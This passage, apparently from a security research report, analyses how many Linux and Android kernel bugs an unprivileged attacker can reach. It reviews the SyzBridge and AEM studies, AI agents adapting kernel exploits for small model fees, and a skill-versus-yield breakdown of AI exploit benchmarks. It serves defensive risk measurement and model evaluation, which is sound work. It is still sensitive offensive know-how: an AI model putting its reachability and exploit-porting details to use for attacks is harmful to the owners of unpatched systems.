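The weights also show which unknown is most worth resolving. Each unknown cell widens the range by its deployment's weight divided by the number of bugs. For the container company, the one unknown in the Docker column accounts for 14 of the 22 percentage points between 28% and 50%, while the three Android unknowns together account for six. Testing the RxRPC flaw once inside a default container would remove those 14 points.

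Weights could represent at least three things. The easiest to explain is the number of machines in use. Because Android phones far outnumber Linux servers, weighting by that number would make the result nearly equal to the Android column, which is the least certain of the four. A hospital or a bank would learn almost nothing about its servers from that result.

Weighting by where attackers get a foothold fits the threat better, because they need one before they can use a local exploit. They usually get in through a stolen login on a shared server, a hacked web application in a container, or a malicious app or web page on a phone. The weights would have to cover starting positions as well as machines, because one Ubuntu server can have both logged-in users and containers, and so belong in two columns. Nobody appears to publish the data, even for CVE-2024-1086, which ransomware gangs have used.

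A third option is to weight each system by its value to an attacker. Root on a machine that runs containers for fifty customers gives an attacker access to all fifty customers' containers. Root adds less on a laptop with one user, because an attacker who controls that user's account can already read most of what is worth stealing. The weights depend on the attacker, since a ransomware gang would value a phone very differently from a government that wants one journalist's messages.

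Footholds are the right basis for a general claim about risk, but a single weighted number isn't very useful without data on them. Publishing the columns separately is more useful because an organization with an inventory of its own machines can then weight them itself.

### SyzBridge: test programs that fail for the wrong reasons

Running each published program on each system can produce a badly wrong matrix, even though it looks like the most reliable method. *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the error can be.

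One study tested 230 memory errors that syzbot, Google's fuzzing service, had found in upstream Linux, most of them between 2020 and 2022. Each came with a program that triggers it. The tests covered 43 releases of Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE, excluding any pair of bug and release where the release already had the patch or was out of support when the bug was found. That left 8,032 pairs. For each pair, the researchers built the distribution's kernel with a memory-error detector added and ran the program as root for up to ten minutes. If the bug appeared, they ran the program again as an ordinary user.

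The original programs almost never worked for an ordinary user. Zou and colleagues then built SyzBridge, a tool that identifies why a program failed and adapts it to the distribution.

| Distribution | Triggered by root, original program | Triggered by an ordinary user, original program | Triggered by an ordinary user, adapted program | Bugs for which a user namespace helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
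| Ubuntu | 55 | 2 | 27 | 26 |
| Fedora | 58 | 3 | 46 | 42 |
| Debian | 33 | 2 | 21 | 18 |
| SUSE | 29 | 1 | 18 | 17 |

On average across the four distributions, the share of bugs that an ordinary user could trigger rose from 0.9% with the raw test programs to 12%. Testing with the raw programs had underestimated reachability by a factor of 14.

Some of the original failures were unrelated to security. syzbot's programs often begin by preparing debugging devices that no distribution ships, even when the bug doesn't need them. On Ubuntu, preinstalled applications had taken most of the devices that the kernel uses to mount disk images, so a program that needed one failed. Distributions also run many background services, which disrupt bugs that depend on timing. One program needed only a single attempt on syzbot's nearly idle kernel but had to retry on the distributions, where it then succeeded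 in under a second.

Other failures involved modules. syzbot builds the common modules into its kernels, but distributions load many of them only on demand. SyzBridge records which kernel functions run on the upstream kernel and on the distribution, and uses the point where the records diverge to identify the missing module. It then checks whether an ordinary user can make the kernel load it. A separate search found 316 modules that an ordinary user could get loaded on Ubuntu 22.04, 236 on Fedora 36, 299 on Debian 11 and 311 on SUSE's enterprise system. These are minimums, because the search could have missed some. The fact that a module isn't currently loaded is therefore weak grounds for a 0.

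The last column of the table matters most for this count. A user namespace helped with 103 of the 112 combinations of bug and distribution that an ordinary user could trigger. Without namespaces, only about nine would remain, roughly 1% of the bugs on each distribution. This is the best available measurement of how much the namespace default changes the reachability of ordinary kernel bugs, as opposed to bugs selected for a bounty.

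The effect on kernelCTF entries should be smaller, because syzbot runs its tests as root and finds many bugs that need privileges. Google's figure for the bounty was 44%. The Debian releases included Debian 10, which reserved user namespaces for root by default. If the researchers enabled them for other users, the Debian figure of 21 is too high for a standard installation.

Adapting a program can't help if the kernel lacks the code the bug needs. Zou and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, each on four distributions. In 120 of the 200 pairs, the distribution's kernel had never received the change that introduced the bug. In another 41, it had the change but left out other code that the bug needed. Because they examined only bugs that had failed, 161 out of 200 overstates how often the necessary code is missing in general. The result still matches the pattern in Manizada's OVSwrap tests.

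The researchers also applied SyzBridge to 282 upstream bugs that looked especially dangerous, mostly because an attacker could use them to write to kernel memory. With the original programs, ordinary users appeared able to trigger only four of them on any of the distributions. After SyzBridge adapted the programs, the number rose to 53. To check that these were real threats, the team picked five with no publicly known exploit and wrote exploits for all five. One worked against the latest Ubuntu with its defenses on. For the other four, the team turned off defenses such as KASLR, so those exploits are stronger evidence that the bugs can be reached than that they endanger a normal machine.

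In a sample of 40 pairs where SyzBridge had failed to trigger a bug, the bug was present in four. Two of those needed more time, with one program triggering the bug within an hour and the other after 23 hours. Wrong zeros distort the measured share most when it is small. If one zero in ten were wrong and the measured share were 12%, the true share would be about 21%.

### AEM: exploits that fail on the next kernel

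SyzBridge deals with reaching the flawed code, but a full exploit has to do much more after that and can fail in more ways. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AEM*, looked at 78 published Linux kernel exploits and found that about 80% were written for a single kernel version. They got 28 of these working, covering 22 vulnerabilities, and ran them on 13 kernels, including two Android and two Ubuntu builds.

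Excluding kernels that lacked the relevant flaw left 182 pairs, each matching an exploit with a kernel other than the one it was written for. The exploits worked unchanged in 92 pairs and failed in 90, but they triggered the bug in all 182. Counting each failed exploit as an unreachable bug would have put the share of pairs with a reachable bug at 51% instead of 100%, at least on test machines set up to suit the exploits.

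Their tool, AEM (for "automated exploit migration"), records how an exploit behaves on the kernel where it works, identifies the memory operations it depends on to succeed, and adjusts the exploit until it behaves the same way on the other kernel. Most of the failures occurred because a data structure was laid out differently on the other kernel, so the exploit wrote to the wrong place. AEM repaired 56 of the 90 failures, taking an average of about 11 hours each, which raised the total from 92 to 148 of the 182 pairs, or 81%. An exploit counted as repaired if it gained the same foothold in the kernel as before, even if it didn't go on to become root.

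Of the 34 remaining failures, 11 were due to a limitation in the software AEM used. In the other 23, Jiang and colleagues judged that the exploit's approach couldn't work on the new kernel. In 10 of those, the kernel had started to store two kinds of object in separate areas of memory, so one could no longer take the other's place. Making these exploits work would require a different object, which AEM wasn't designed to find.

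AI agents can now adapt exploits to other kernels. All 34 adaptations in the Android study by Shehada and Qian worked, half of them on a newer build of the same kernel branch and half on a neighboring branch. On neighboring branches, the agent often had to replace objects that were no longer suitable, the sort of change that AEM left to other tools. The median adaptation cost $11.59 in model fees on the same branch and $32.51 on a neighboring one. The 34 out of 34 isn't directly comparable with 56 out of 90, because the two studies used different bugs and kernels and the agent had to move only exploits that it had written itself. Still, at these prices, whether an exploit runs unmodified on a system is a much weaker indication than it used to be of the effort an attacker would need.

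Exploits for other software can also fail when the software version changes. *Diffploit*, a more recent tool for flaws in open-source libraries, addresses failures caused by changes in what triggers the flaw and by changes in the environment that stop the test from building or running. SyzBridge found that for kernel bugs, the environment was a much more common cause of failure than the trigger.

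### Unknown routes and missing patches

Since *r* counts only known routes, a share calculated from it is a lower bound that can rise without any change to the system. GrapheneOS's statement in May 2026 would have justified a 0 for Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw on Android, but by November Shehada and Qian's exploit had made it a 1. Each 0 should therefore be recorded with a date and a specific barrier, such as "AppArmor denies the capability" rather than "the exploit failed", so that someone can check later whether the barrier still holds.

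A separate variable, *v*(*i*,*d*), represents patch state and is 1 if the kernel on deployment *d* still has flaw *i*. An attacker can use the flaw only if both *r* and *v* are 1. Separating the two is useful because security scanners usually check only *v*.

In Shehada and Qian's random sample of 25 CVEs, 18 of the flaws were still in the Android kernel. A scanner that compared patches would have reported all 18, but the agent rated only two as worth trying from an app.

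Even *v* is hard to establish from version numbers. *KernJC* (2024), a tool that builds test machines containing a chosen kernel flaw, found 128 kernel vulnerabilities for which the US National Vulnerability Database listed affected versions incorrectly. Distributions also copy changes into older kernels, so the reliable check is to look for the faulty change and its fix in the source of the kernel the machine runs.

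A 1 in the matrix stays dangerous until the system is patched. Shehada and Qian timed eight Pixel fixes. Each took more than 60 days from the upstream patch, and the median wait was 149.5 days even when counted from the CVE's publication.

### Separating an AI model's skill from its usable yield

The same matrix can turn a score on an AI benchmark into a statement about a deployment. Let *s*(*i*) be 1 if a model exploited bug *i* in a test that allowed it to reach the bug. Two different fractions then describe how the model would do on deployment *d*:

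skill(*d*) = successes on bugs reachable on *d* / all bugs reachable on *d*

yield(*d*) = successes on bugs reachable on *d* / all bugs in the corpus

So yield(*d*) = share(*d*) × skill(*d*). Skill measures how well the model writes exploits where the system allows them, while yield measures how much of the corpus the model can turn into attacks on that system.

Models with the same overall score can differ a lot in both skill and yield. Suppose two models each exploit 20 of 100 bugs, and 40 of the 100 are reachable inside a default container. Only four of the first model's successes are among those 40, because it is mainly good at exploiting nf_tables, while 16 of the second model's are. In the container, the first model has a skill of 10% and a yield of 4%, and the second has a skill of 40% and a yield of 16%.

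This calculation isn't possible for GPT-5.5's 22 kernel successes on *ExploitGym*, because the published results don't identify which of the 193 tasks need a namespace. If 10 of the 22 needed one, for example, the yield on a system that blocks namespaces would fall from 11.4% to 6.2%. The skill would depend on how many of the 193 tasks needed one. If 85 did, GPT-5.5 would have solved 12 of the remaining 108, or 11%. If 130 did, it would have solved 12 of 63, or 19%, and would look more skilled on the stricter system. All of these figures assume KASLR is off, as in the benchmark's main test. A realistic yield would require measuring *s* with the deployment's other defenses switched on.

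Some of the tasks that *ExploitGym* takes from syzbot may also not apply to real deployments. SyzBridge found that many syzbot bugs never reached a distribution's kernel, and that an ordinary user could trigger only about 12% of its sample on a typical distribution. That figure may be too low for *ExploitGym*, which favors severe bugs. Success on one of these tasks shows skill, but it doesn't count toward yield until someone checks that a real distribution contains the bug.

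The Android study is a rare case where the results allow both calculations. Of its 152 bugs, 38 were triggered and 17 exploited, so the share is 25% (38/152), the skill 45% (17/38) and the yield 11% (17/152).

Those figures also show a weakness in the method. The agent had to find the routes from an app to the 38 bugs, so a better agent might have raised the share as well as the skill. Share and skill separate most cleanly when people establish *r* independently of the model being tested. If a model finds a new route, the matrix should change for every model tested.

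### One reachable bug is enough

An attacker needs only one bug that works, so an average can be the wrong summary of a deployment. If a machine has *k* unpatched bugs and each is independently reachable with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is reachable is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10% and *k* is 20, that chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

| Share of bugs reachable | 5 unpatched bugs | 20 unpatched bugs | 100 unpatched bugs |
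|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Halving the share of bugs an attacker can reach can thus cut the chance of reaching at least one by much less than half. If a restriction lowers the share from 20% to 10% on a machine with 20 unpatched bugs, that chance falls only from 99% to 88%. On a machine with two unpatched bugs, the same restriction cuts it from 36% to 19%. Restricting namespaces therefore helps most when administrators also patch quickly.

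An attacker who relies on an AI model may reach a bug but fail to exploit it, so *p* should be the yield for that attacker. With a share of 10% and the Android agent's skill of 45%, *p* is 4.5%, and the chance with 20 unpatched bugs drops from 88% to 60%.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption of independence. A machine that blocks user namespaces does so for every nf_tables and traffic-control bug at once. In an extreme case, one machine in ten would leave all 20 bugs reachable and the other nine would leave none. The average share of reachable bugs would still be 10%, but an attacker with all 20 exploits would succeed on only 10% of the machines. Real systems lie between that case and full independence, because some bugs share a barrier and others, such as GhostLock, have none.

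A complete column makes a probability unnecessary, because the attacker can reach a flaw if any row has a 1 for both *r* and *v*. By that test, the four deployments in the matrix are equally exposed while GhostLock is unpatched, even though their shares range from 20% to 80%. Similarly, Shehada and Qian covered the entire time two Pixel models were on sale with 17 exploits.

The average becomes useful again once patching starts, because *N* times the share is the number of bugs an administrator has to fix before none is reachable. On RHEL 9, that is four of the five. On Ubuntu 26.04 or in a default Docker container, the bugs to fix are GhostLock and perhaps the RxRPC flaw. Patching GhostLock first would close every confirmed route on those two systems but leave three open on RHEL 9.
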